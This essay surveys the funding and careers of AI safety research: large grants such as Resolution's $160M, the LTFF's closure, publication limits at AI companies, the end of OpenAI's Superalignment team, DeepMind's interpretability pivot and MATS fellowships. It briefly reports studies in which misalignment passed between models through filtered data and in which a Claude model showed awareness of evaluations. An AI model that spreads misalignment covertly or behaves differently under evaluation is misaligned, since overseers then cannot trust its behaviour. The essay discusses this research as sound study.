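Resolution was a month old when it announced its $160 million grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of the total, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

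Coefficient Giving approved funding for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute even faster, 12 days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that up to 30 mathematics faculty will spend a semester in the San Francisco area, working with the people who develop the most advanced models.

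The research is risky because nobody knows whether Resolution can find a way to align superintelligent systems with high confidence. Resolution also counts discovering why alignment is hard as a useful result. The extra $52 million depends on staff and computing needs, not on whether a particular idea works, so Resolution can report a failure without losing that money. In Manso's terms, the grant tolerates early failure, and it provides enough money to keep exploring afterwards.

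The people behind these projects, however, have track records about as strong as this field allows. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists among its founders Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at UK AISI, who had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Redwood had a record of starting research agendas that others joined. In 12 days, a funder can learn much more about a Fields medallist than about whether a semester with mathematicians will make AI safer.

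Coefficient Giving seems willing to take large risks on research when it trusts the researchers. This could work well. HHMI funded proven scientists generously, and they produced more hits and more flops, though this may be partly because of whom it chose. But the approach does little for an unknown researcher with an equally good idea. For Tailwind grants of $20 million or more, Coefficient Giving also expects "a meaningful likelihood of success". That is more cautious than in 2016, when it was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail.

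It has also backed unproven people, with much less money. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The 2025 letter presents MATS as an example of how early bets grow. But this is one success remembered in hindsight, and readers could better judge how often small bets succeed if they had a list of the others from those years.

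Distributing as much money through small grants as through large ones would overwhelm a funder's staff. A funder could pay for about 5,300 tests at $30,000 each with $160 million. If each application takes 20 hours to investigate, the successful ones alone would take one person more than 50 years. A grant to a large organisation passes that work to its managers, who decide which ideas their own researchers test. Resolution also has a small regranting budget and plans to spend part of it on alignment research elsewhere.

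### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers decided to close it in August 2026. One of them, Caleb Parikh, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He disagrees with Muehlhauser about the main problem. He doesn't think evaluators' hours are the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and he worries more about whether anyone notices and acts on important things that the field underrates.

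Parikh thinks full-time grantmaking is poor preparation for choosing projects. Grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations, so without many years of earlier experience they rarely understand any area deeply. That makes it hard for them to be confident enough to back promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". Past commitments to the community also make it harder for them to change their minds quickly.

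A critic who commented on Mendel's post made a similar complaint about Coefficient Giving. The critic thought it could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers had the technical understanding to recognise such work. The critic had sent Coefficient Giving the names of about ten people who had that understanding. Many of them didn't want to give up research for a full-time post but were interested in regranting.

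The Long-Term Future Fund had tried something close to that. It relied mainly on people who made grants alongside their main work in research, policy or running organisations. The weakness of this model is that other work can draw them away. Parikh says he and his colleagues found opportunities that seemed more valuable, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, started Lightcone Commons. More depth may also help unusual ideas less than Parikh hopes. In the medical school experiment, the reviewers who knew a subject best gave the lowest scores.

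His other reason was legal. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, could easily make most of its grants. But many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These took disproportionate time and exposed the charity to legal or reputational risk. He increasingly chose what to consider based on what the charity could handle. He calls this a reasonable choice for the charity but not one he wanted to keep making.

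A funder could turn down an independent researcher's excellent test because paying an individual is difficult, and the researcher would never see that this was the reason. Applying through a university or a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives and manages money on someone else's behalf) can remove some of the difficulty.

The fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Much of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons. Parikh says the new fund can still make unusual grants and that the charity is working to make them easier.

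### What one dominant funder changes

In Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and a little over half of that expected for 2026. Its share may be falling, but the 2026 figures are mostly plans and estimates.

Coefficient Giving's exclusions matter more than any other funder's. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked at groups that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, had stopped funding. He guessed that many of them could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He also estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win a grant in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round. If the standard doubles, a long shot that would barely have qualified with a 5% chance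 of success needs a 10% chance.

Todd also noted that many organisations got 80% of their money from one donor, which he called an extreme degree of centralisation. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though it hopes to find others. Some organisations have broader support. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

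There is a good case that concentration makes bold bets easier. The Resolution grant is about 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so most of the year's giving would be unaffected if it failed completely. The grant is more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2025. Smaller funders could have shared the cost, but persuading each of them would probably have taken more than six weeks. Berger gives this argument some support from inside Coefficient Giving. He says in the 2025 letter that growing and working with more donors creates a natural temptation to be cautious, and that he wants to keep making bets that seem weird.

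The case is much weaker for cheap ideas. Suppose Coefficient Giving were split into five funders with $200 million a year each, and each had a 10% chance of appreciating an unfamiliar idea. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would back it would be about 41% (1 − 0.9^5), compared with 10% for a single funder. None of the five could comfortably spend $160 million on one organisation, but all could afford a $50,000 test. The gain would be smaller if the five shared advisers.

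## Choosing an employer that will allow the test

An employed researcher has to persuade a manager instead of a grantmaker. How hard that is depends partly on the kind of employer. One that provides plenty of computing power may also restrict what its staff study or publish.

| Employer | Who sets the question | Time without results | Compute | Model access | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
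| Frontier AI company | Team leaders, within company priorities | Until priorities change | Most, but shared with products and training | Best, but uneven between staff | Needs company approval |
| Nonprofit | Its leaders, within what donors will fund | Usually the length of a grant | What grants can buy | Open models, others by arrangement | Mostly its own decision |
| University | Professors, within what grants will fund | Years for a PhD, longer with tenure | Usually little | Mostly open models | Free, but formal review is slow |
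| Government institute | Staff, within a government remit | Depends on budgets and ministers | Varies | Some company models before release | Security and company agreements may limit it |
| Independent work | The researcher | Until the money runs out | Very little | Open models and paid services | Free |

Open models are models whose internal parameters anyone can download. Individual teams differ a lot, and the entries for government institutes are the least certain.

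### Who chooses the question, and for how long

Frontier AI companies used to give some researchers a lot of freedom. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), he recalls being fairly well insulated from commercial work even as the company built its business, but he suspects this would be harder now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a remark quoted by Arb Research that he very rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers choose for themselves. That may be true of well-known researchers, but a new employee should not count on having that freedom.

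A supportive team can also disappear. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, says in the discussion under his essay *What just happened?* (2026) that he left OpenAI mainly because a colleague's team dissolved. He could have stayed, but with much less research freedom.

Universities nominally give researchers more time. A doctoral student may have six years, and a tenured professor can pursue an unfashionable question for decades. But students and grants still pull research toward popular subjects. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain why language researchers took up interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Pay is also an obstacle, since the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

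Nonprofits try to combine a university's freedom with a company's speed, but most depend on donors. Having several donors can give a project more time. FAR.AI said in January 2026 that its mix of funders lets it offer long-term posts and keep its focus when funding conditions change. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. A researcher there still needs the nonprofit's leaders to like the idea.

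Government institutes have attracted some researchers who were uneasy about working for companies. Geoffrey Irving wrote, when explaining why he joined UK AISI, that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct but found them uncomfortable to live with day to day. He has since helped to found Resolution. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, joined the US government and has recently gone back to spending more time on theory. Two careers are weak evidence, but anyone with a long theoretical project has reason to ask how much of a government job consists of testing models and advising officials.

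### Compute and access to models

According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, a number no university could supply. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a broader shift of data, computing power and skilled people from universities to private companies. As companies become more secretive about their best models, academics find it harder to examine the models or reproduce the companies' results.

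Even a company with huge data centres may have little compute to spare for a risky experiment. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that safety research, research into more capable models and paying customers all compete for the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and demand for it has historically exceeded supply. Gan's model assumes that a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Doubling safety's share would then mean taking a tenth of the compute used for capability research or a ninth of the compute used for customers. A manager who refuses a large request may think the idea is good but not worth delaying a model for.

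Access to models is also uneven inside companies. Some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do. A job at a frontier company therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher can inspect its best model, let alone retrain it.

Many first tests don't need the best model. The comparison of satisficing and maximising described earlier would use two small open models, so a university group or an independent researcher could run it. Arb Research notes that Chinese companies mostly publish their models' parameters as soon as training finishes but keep the training data private. An outsider can look for a deceptive pattern inside such a model but would struggle to trace it to the examples that produced it. Someone testing an idea about how training shapes a model may need a job at an AI company or have to train a smaller model from scratch.

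Government institutes have more access to models than outsiders do, but less than the companies that build them. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have tested some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. However, permission to query a model does not necessarily include access to its internals.

### Permission to publish

Companies began to restrict publication around 2022, as they started selling products. A former OpenAI employee described the review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The same person said the prospect of a refusal affects which projects people take on. When someone drops an idea for this reason, there is no rejected proposal or failed experiment, so nobody outside can count it.

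Google DeepMind had similar controls. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, someone who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company discouraged researchers from talking about existential risk from AI. The safety team could publish more only after months of internal campaigning, and what it published still had to be positive in tone. The resistance came mostly from middle managers, and conditions improved as the subject became more respectable.

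Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on *scalable oversight* (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check), writes in the same discussion that he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work only applies known techniques to Anthropic's own systems, and some would reveal how the company trains its models. Some also makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who don't want to help competitors.

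Outside the companies, researchers can usually post a paper or a forum article as soon as it is ready. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The freedom to publish matters especially for a high-risk idea, because the test may produce only a documented failure.

### Why companies favour work that improves the next model

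Suppose an exploratory safety project costs a company $10 million and has a 5% chance of finding a method worth $400 million to the whole industry. Its expected value is $20 million, twice its cost. But if rivals adopt the method too, the company might keep only a quarter of the benefit, or $5 million on average. Spending the same $10 million to make the next model more reliable might have an 80% chance of earning the company $15 million, or $12 million on average. A company that cares only about profit will choose the second project, although the first is worth more to the industry as a whole.

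The company could keep more of the benefit by keeping the method secret, but then the researcher could not publish it. Rivals would have to rediscover the method or do without it.

Trout adds that competition does encourage safety work when customers notice the result. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win a lot of business, so companies spend heavily on the problem. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, especially for a young company under pressure to raise revenue quickly. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends mandatory insurance, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

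In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a related problem in a mathematical model of one AI provider serving several competing firms. The provider's safety training helps all the firms, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. The firms generally invest more than would maximise their industry's total profit, because having fewer accidents than its rivals gives a firm an edge. The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. It supports the general claim about uncaptured benefits but doesn't directly address long-range research.

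If these arguments are right, a company will readily pay to fix a visible fault but will be reluctant to fund an idea that might matter in five years. Some companies have funded such ideas anyway. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder who had long warned about the risks of advanced AI, started the company's technical safety team well before it had a chatbot to sell. Anthropic paid for early interpretability research under Chris Olah that even Ngo, a severe critic of the company, considers scientifically valuable. Leaders who believe in a line of research can fund it despite weak commercial incentives, but the research then depends on those leaders staying and keeping their influence.

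### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured to this work.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI already had. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total after three years.

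In May 2024, about ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it was integrating the work across its wider research. Arb Research's 2025 review listed several other safety teams at the company but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda.

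The team closed long before anyone could know whether its approach would work. It had published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but no result had shown that the larger plan was hopeless. A famous leader, a public promise and a four-year schedule did not protect the project from a disagreement inside the company. The company could have made a firmer promise by specifying how much compute the team would get each quarter, who could take it away, and what would happen if the team's leaders left.

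The idea of automating alignment research, which was central to the Superalignment plan, survived. Leike moved to Anthropic, where Ngo thinks he has played a large part in the effort to do this. A researcher whose employer drops a project may be able to continue it elsewhere if the contract allows it and the essential results are public.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its investment in *sparse autoencoders* because of an experiment. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognise, which would be a large step toward reverse engineering a whole model.

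In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether these features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared sparse autoencoders with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. The probes did better and took little compute. Because of this result and other work at the time, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

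Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The study does not rule out other uses. It is not fully independent of the DeepMind result, because two of its five authors belonged to the DeepMind team.

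By July, Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had given up hope of reverse engineering models completely. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that recognising 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, should still help if combined with other methods. In December the team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team would now choose problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, practical tests that stand in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers were studying a Claude model's awareness of evaluations. Simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

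The new approach still allows exploratory work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends giving such work a time limit and then checking what it has found on a proxy task. It also advises trying the simplest method first and inventing a new one only if that fails. Someone with a high-risk idea could propose a project with a fixed period of exploration, followed by a comparison in which another method might do better.

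This is a good way to stop a bet. The team compared the method with a cheap alternative, published a disappointing result and went on to other work. Its members could keep their jobs without pretending that the method was succeeding.

Whether it stopped the right thing is less clear. Detecting harmful requests is a fair test of whether sparse autoencoders are useful now, but it reveals little about whether anyone could ever describe a large model completely. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability takes extra resources and then has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. The projects that score well survive, and they may not be the ones that produced understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. That is true,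 but anyone can say the same about research that is going nowhere, so a manager cannot use it to decide which projects to keep.

The team also urged other researchers, in companies and universities, to follow its example. If many do, researchers who want to reverse engineer a whole model will lose several possible employers at once, because of much the same evidence. That would make one well-funded group that disagrees more valuable.

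### Ngo's criticism of pragmatic alignment

Ngo thinks a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment" is a deeper problem for safety research inside companies than scarce compute or cautious lawyers. In this culture, researchers accept almost any argument that a project will help AI go well, and almost never challenge people who misuse such arguments. He believes this allowed alignment researchers to speed up the development of powerful AI in the name of safety.

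Ngo's main example is training on human ratings, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a long-range proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. In Irving's proposal, called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Work on human ratings was supposed to be a first step toward such methods. It ended up making chatbots pleasant to use, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built on it. But Ngo writes that the next step mostly never happened. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on such supervision at OpenAI, and neither made much progress.

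He tells a similar story about WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model search the internet. Some researchers joined because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. Another former colleague recalls arguing at the time that this was a poor reason to do the work. OpenAI later reused much of the project's code for ChatGPT.

A company can use a high-risk, long-range idea to justify a project, then test only the part that improves its product. A researcher with such an idea could spend years on preliminary work for a test that nobody ever runs.

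Ngo objects to people gaining power by promising one thing and then doing the opposite, though he doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has made the world worse. He wants more research aimed at deep scientific understanding, and he wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their plans depend on and to admit when those beliefs prove false.

Marks gives the most detailed reply. He defends starting with simple methods, because otherwise nobody can tell what a complicated one adds. If debate seemed to work, a researcher who had never studied ordinary human ratings could not tell whether the debate or the ratings produced the result. The sparse autoencoder case supports him, since the comparison with a simple probe exposed the method's weakness. He also doubts that anyone, including Ngo, can reliably recognise progress by argument alone, and he sees practical applications as a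 way to separate real insights from illusions.

Marks accepts that he would probably have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and says he should rethink his career if those choices made things worse overall. But he wants Ngo to count the benefits too. He says today's models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, write out reasoning that people can monitor, and are useful for some tasks whose answers are hard to check. Ngo answers that much of this was luck. He also thinks estimates of what would have happened otherwise are too easy to skew toward what a person already wants to do. Another participant replies that banning such reasoning would rule out too many potentially good strategies.

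Ngo's history is good evidence that a company can turn safety research into product development without anyone planning it. It is much weaker evidence that AI would be safer if those researchers had stayed away, because nobody can observe that alternative and he declines to estimate it. A researcher can still check whether a proposed measure of safety would improve anyway as models became more capable. If it would, the company probably has its own reasons to pay for the work. The paper *Safetywashing* found that about half the safety benchmarks it tested closely tracked general capability, as one of its authors reports in the discussion.

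Staying outside also has drawbacks. Jan Kulveit of ACS, a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his colleagues noticed several promising ways to make language models more capable. They chose not to write them up and worked on theory instead. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since 2026. Kulveit points out that people get almost no credit for avoiding harmful steps.

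Ngo and Marks disagree more about history than about jobs. Marks thinks that helping a favourite company advance faster is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He prefers company safety teams, government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI, and nonprofits including METR, Redwood Research, Transluce and Truthful AI. He thinks that whether members of company safety teams should leave for an institute or nonprofit depends on the person. He also warns that companies can give routine alignment work to engineers with no special interest in safety, so a committed researcher adds less by doing it.

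### Questions to ask before joining

A researcher should describe the intended test to the future manager and ask whether the employer would allow it. Answers about particular projects, people and dates are much more useful than general assurances about academic freedom.

- **Which project here has gone longest without a result?** Ask what happened to the people who worked on it, and whether they could choose their next project.
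- **Who could stop my test, and what evidence would justify stopping it?** A manager who can name a comparison in advance is less likely to end the project because of a change in fashion.
- **How much compute did someone at my level use last month?** Ask what happens to that allowance when the company is training a new model or customer demand jumps.
- **Which models could I use in my first week?** If the idea needs a model's internals, training data or earlier versions, ask about each of them separately.
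- **Who has to approve a paper, and what did they last refuse?** Ask to see a negative result that the employer has published, and how long approval took.
- **What happens if my manager leaves?** Find out whether the budget and the compute belong to the team or depend on one person's influence.
- **How much of the team's time went on the next product last year?** If the long-range test comes after a more practical first stage, ask for a date when it will begin.
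- **Could I continue the work elsewhere?** The contract should make clear who owns unpublished ideas and code, and whether a former employee may describe a failed experiment.

Marks advises people to discuss an offer from an AI company with someone thoughtful who doesn't work at one, because the company's staff may stress the favourable evidence. Someone who recently left the team is the most useful person to ask these questions.

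## Choosing a first project in fellowships and early jobs

Most newcomers to AI safety are still looking for a first job, usually through a fellowship, so they can't yet bargain with an employer over a risky idea. In autumn 2026 MATS offered ten weeks with a mentor, a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing and meals. Frontier AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic reports that over 80% of its first fellows produced papers, and that more than 40% then joined the company full-time.

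A fellow's first project is also part of a job application. If an experiment fails in week eight, the fellow has no time to try another and may have little to show an employer. A low-risk project makes that much less likely.

### Papers and references

At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. MATS reported a figure of over 60% for the winter 2023–24 cohort. Publications also help people get into the fellowship. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection data and found that publication record was the most consistent signal in an application.

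In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. General praise from a professor counted for little.

A reference may not protect a fellow whose risky project failed. A mentor who meets the fellow every week can vouch for the effort behind the project, but may not judge that effort separately from the result. Mentors rate fellows on four dimensions, and MATS found that a single overall impression explained 60–70% of the variation in those ratings. A disappointing result could lower that impression, even if the fellow chose a good question and tested it well.

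Many interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Some still wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Those trials would produce less research and leave even less time to test a risky idea.

Some unlikely ideas fit into a fellowship. Fellows at Anthropic studied whether one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models came from the same base model. An experiment like this produces a clear result fairly quickly. Someone developing a new theory of how goals form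 in AI systems would probably have much less to show after ten weeks.

### What employers wanted in 2024 and 2025

MATS sorts researchers into three types in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), which draws on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of that year. *Iterators* run experiments quickly, usually within an existing research agenda. *Connectors* develop new ideas and agendas. *Amplifiers* manage people and projects, and explain the work to others.

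| | 2024 report | Late 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Most organisations wanted them | Still in strongest demand |
| Connectors | Few organisations wanted more | Most technical organisations expect them to matter more within two years |
| Amplifiers | Growing organisations wanted them | Demand is increasing |
| Supervision | Experts had little time to develop Connectors | A lack of senior supervisors is a major limit on hiring |

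In 2024, some of the demand for Iterators came from safety teams at frontier AI companies, which had long lists of experiments and too few people to run them. Small nonprofits had usually grown up around one founder's idea and didn't need another person with a different one. One interviewee said that many "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

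By late 2025, employers expected AI to take over much of the routine experimental work. They thought that demand for junior people to do this work would fall within two to five years, and that judgement about what to study would become more valuable.

Both reports are weak evidence about the size of these changes. MATS describes the newer one as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. In 2024, "Connector" meant someone who links experiments to theory, but the newer report applies it to people who create entirely new research paradigms, so some of the apparent change in demand could come from the changed definition.

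The jobs expected for Connectors may also never appear. When a reader of the newer report asked its author, John Teichman, what would happen then, he replied that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up. He added that companies still wanted Iterators but were starting to look for people who combined both roles. Newcomers who prepare only to set agendas may therefore find no jobs, but preparing only to run experiments is also risky because AI may soon make that skill less valuable.

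Supervisors are in short supply, and a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so employers are cautious and hire those who need little help. (Some larger employers had supervisors to spare but no permission to add staff.) A supervisor with time for one newcomer has good reason to choose someone who will advance the team's current work. An unfamiliar idea takes more of the supervisor's time because the supervisor and newcomer have to work out what a good result would look like.

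### Alice, Bob and the case against easy problems

The alignment theorist John Wentworth (2024) thinks pressures like these have shaped the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two researchers. Alice works directly on the problem she thinks matters most, can't find a way to make progress and eventually leaves. Bob picks an easier problem and gets small results, so his funder pays for more. After enough rounds of funding, most of the people left are like Bob, even if nobody ever decided that Alice's problem was unimportant.

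Wentworth calls the result "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In the story, people who attempt hard problems leave the field more often than people who don't. This selection effect is plausible, but its size depends heavily on how harshly funders treat failure. With the renewal rates from the earlier example, 76% for safe projects and 23.5% for risky ones, people with safe projects would grow from half of the group to 91% after two renewals. With rates of 45% and 34%, close to the largest gap found at NIH, they would make up only 64%.

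Wentworth also makes a much stronger claim, that most of the field works on the wrong problems. The selection claim could be true without it. If Alice's problem is impossible to solve or unimportant, the field loses little when she leaves. Wentworth mostly takes the stronger claim as given, and a critic who later reviewed the post complained that the material it links to doesn't adequately explain why he believes that claim.

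That critic thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. If two problems are equally important and one is ten times easier to make progress on, a researcher should normally start with the easier one. Work on easy problems can also help researchers understand hard ones. The owl experiment was simple, but it is relevant to a serious problem because developers may be unable to find the harmful part of their training data by reading it.

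People also learn how to do research from quick results. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop judgement by running many experiments, predicting the outcomes and seeing where they were wrong. Bob may make twenty such predictions while Alice is still trying to define her problem. But interviewees thought Connectors learn mainly by reading widely and arguing with other experts over a long period. Bob's training may therefore not prepare him for Alice's problem, and Alice will struggle to get the training she needs if the experts have no time to talk to her.

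Another reply is that Alice may have failed. Suppose 20% of the people who attempt a hard problem are on a productive path, and half of them have nothing to show after two years, compared with 95% of the rest. If Alice has nothing to show, the chance that she is on a productive path falls from 20% to about 12%. This gives a funder some reason to lower its estimate, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most people who attempt a hard problem have nothing to show after two years. A funder would learn more from how Alice works, including which approaches she has ruled out and whether other specialists find her reasons convincing.

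Leo Gao commented on the post that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, a majority of Bobs isn't alarming as long as enough capable people keep working on the hardest problems. Researchers disagree about how many do.

A more sympathetic reviewer found Wentworth's account of streetlighting insightful but objected to his picture of good research. The reviewer argued that researchers with well-developed taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at one big problem. If so, a first project can be worthwhile without attacking the hardest problem.

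A fellowship could test how a risky first project affects careers by comparing applicants with similar records, some of whom started on a risky project and some on a safe one, and checking who was still in the field three years later. MATS already holds application data for five cohorts and has surveyed its alumni. The comparison would be imperfect because people who choose risky projects may differ in other ways, but it would be much better evidence than a hypothetical example of two researchers.

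Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD. He has tried training people and now thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that its habits don't lead them to choose easier work. The critic replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, though that figure doesn't show how many had the level of technical skill Wentworth wants.

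The Mathematical AI Safety Institute tries part of this remedy, but its mathematicians will work alongside AI developers, so it won't test whether separating them helps.

### What fellows work on

A fellow usually chooses from the projects mentors offer. MATS selects its mentors first and then lets them choose fellows, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Funders also influence the choice, since the number of places depends partly on how much funders like the mentors.

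The mix of projects can change quickly. In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved testing models for dangerous abilities or demonstrating those dangers, and a fifth involved reverse engineering a model's inner workings. The following winter, 52% of presentations featured interpretability. The two counts use different categories, so the exact increase is unclear. About half the winter cohort was gaining experience in interpretability about a year before Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back on one of the most popular interpretability methods.

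MATS itself thought this was too much interpretability. It worried that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, could accidentally steer the whole field. It planned to reduce interpretability's share and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. The next summer's cohort had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, and MATS describes its selection of mentors as the broadest up to then. A programme with enough mentors to choose from can evidently correct a concentration like this within months.

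More recent figures are grouped by broad track instead of individual project. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers summer 2026, when 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Applicants could select several tracks, so some are counted in more than one.

| Track selected | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
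| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |

Only 19 of the 126 people with offers had not selected the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants must have selected it too. Mentors ranked 33% of the theory applicants they saw, compared with 23% of the empirical applicants. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical ones. Theory mentors may have had too few places, or they may have ranked more people than they intended to take. None of these numbers measures how much risk fellows take, because an empirical project can be risky and a theoretical one routine.

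MATS's screening before mentors review applications favours people with related experience. On the empirical track, research skills made up half an applicant's score, and MATS cut that part by 40% for people whose experience was far from the subjects they applied for. A physicist with a perfect research record could therefore lose a fifth of the total score, although Wentworth wants to recruit such people. The discount may be reasonable for a ten-week project, because a newcomer has to spend several of those weeks learning the basics.

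Research taste, the ability to choose good questions, is also hard to screen for. The 2025 interviewees described it as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that a test of research taste only slightly improved predictions of which applicants mentors would rank. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors later rated them. In three earlier cohorts, everything in the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A rejection from a fellowship is therefore weak evidence about someone's ability, and even weaker evidence about an idea.

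### Fewer agenda-setters, then fewer mentors

Today's fellows are the most obvious source of future mentors, so a small difference in who stays can grow. Suppose a field has 90 mentors on established agendas and 10 on unusual ones, and each trains ten people every five years. Two of every ten people trained on established agendas become mentors, but only one of every ten trained on unusual agendas does, because fewer employers want people with that background.

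| | Established agendas | Unusual agendas | Unusual share |
|---|---|---|---|
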